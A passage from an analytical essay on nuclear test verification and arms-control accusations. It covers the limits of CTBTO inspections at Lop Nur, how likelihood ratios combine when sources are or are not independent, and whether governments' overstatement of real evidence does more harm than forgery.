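An inspection in 2020 could have settled more, because radioactive gas from a nuclear explosion can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, and conventional explosives produce none. But the CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including by China and the United States. The most useful gases decay within weeks or months, so inspectors arriving now would probably have to drill for longer-lived debris without knowing exactly where to look.

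Seismometers closer to Lop Nur would help with any future event. Yeaw said China had refused to allow them about as close as the United States allows them near its Nevada site, according to the Star Tribune. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* recommends that nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures to show that work at their former test sites is permitted. The United States and China have discussed the suspected tests in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled test looks like, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

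### How evidence combines

Investigators can build a strong case from several weak items, but only if the items are independent. Suppose a document has a 50% chance of surfacing if Norland is guilty and a 10% chance if it is innocent. Its likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise the probability of a violation from 5% to 21%. If a second document has the same ratio and an independent origin, investigators can multiply the two:

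5 × 5 = 25

The probability of a violation then rises to 57%.

Now suppose the same person supplied both documents. People who have supplied one document will probably supply another, whether they are real leakers or forgers. If a real leaker would do so 90% of the time and a forger 85% of the time, the second document has a ratio of only 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. The combined ratio is 5.3, and the probability rises to 22%, barely more than with one document.

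The second document can even weaken the case, because a real leaker may have had access to only one file, while a forger can always produce more. If a real leaker would find a second document only 50% of the time, the combined ratio falls to 2.9, and the probability of a violation drops to 13%.

Investigators often do not know whether two items share an origin, and even a small chance that they do can greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose that, if Norland is innocent, there is a 10% chance that the first document came from a forger who was certain to produce the second as well. Otherwise, the second document still has a 10% chance of surfacing. Its overall chance of surfacing is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19%, and the combined ratio falls from 25 to 13. Tracing where each report came from can therefore be more useful than finding another report. Nobody did this in time with the Italian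 and French reports on Niger.

Genuine evidence can share a weakness too. If ten more stations had recorded the event at Lop Nur, seismologists could have located it better and might have ruled out an earthquake. But a chemical explosion would have produced much the same waves as a nuclear one at every station, so the likelihood ratios for distinguishing the two would still multiply to about 1. A trace of radioactive gas would have added far more, because chemical explosives could not have produced it. Investigators should look for evidence that doesn't share the weaknesses of the evidence they already have.

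### Is overstatement worse than forgery?

One objection to focusing on forgery is that governments do more harm by exaggerating real evidence, or by showing only the part that suits them. This objection has considerable support. Iraq did buy the aluminium tubes that were central to the nuclear case against it, but almost certainly for conventional rockets. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) says that President Trump nevertheless had no evidence for the "imminent threat" he used to justify attacking Iran in February 2026. In both cases, real evidence supported a much weaker conclusion than the one the government announced.

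Overstatement is also easier than forgery, and probably more common. It requires no accomplice, and no laboratory can expose it by examining the evidence. In 2020, FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* said that an American report on other countries' compliance offered little evidence for its charges.

Others can correct an overstatement quickly if they have the data. The CTBTO answered Yeaw's claim the same day, and NORSAR answered it two days later. The false claims about Niger's uranium lasted far longer because so few people saw the papers. Forgery can also create a case when there is no evidence to exaggerate. Forgery and exaggeration often occur together, as when Curveball invented the mobile laboratories and American analysts exaggerated the evidence for them by claiming "high confidence".

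The objection is probably right about which practice is more common, but the Iraq case doesn't clearly show which does more harm. Checking authenticity is necessary, but it would not have helped with the tubes. Accusers should also have to publish the underlying measurements where they can, and say how likely those measurements would be if the accused state were innocent. Detecting selective use of evidence requires access to the whole collection. A government can choose which pages of a captured archive to show, but it can't withhold the monitoring network's records in the same way, because other members receive them too.
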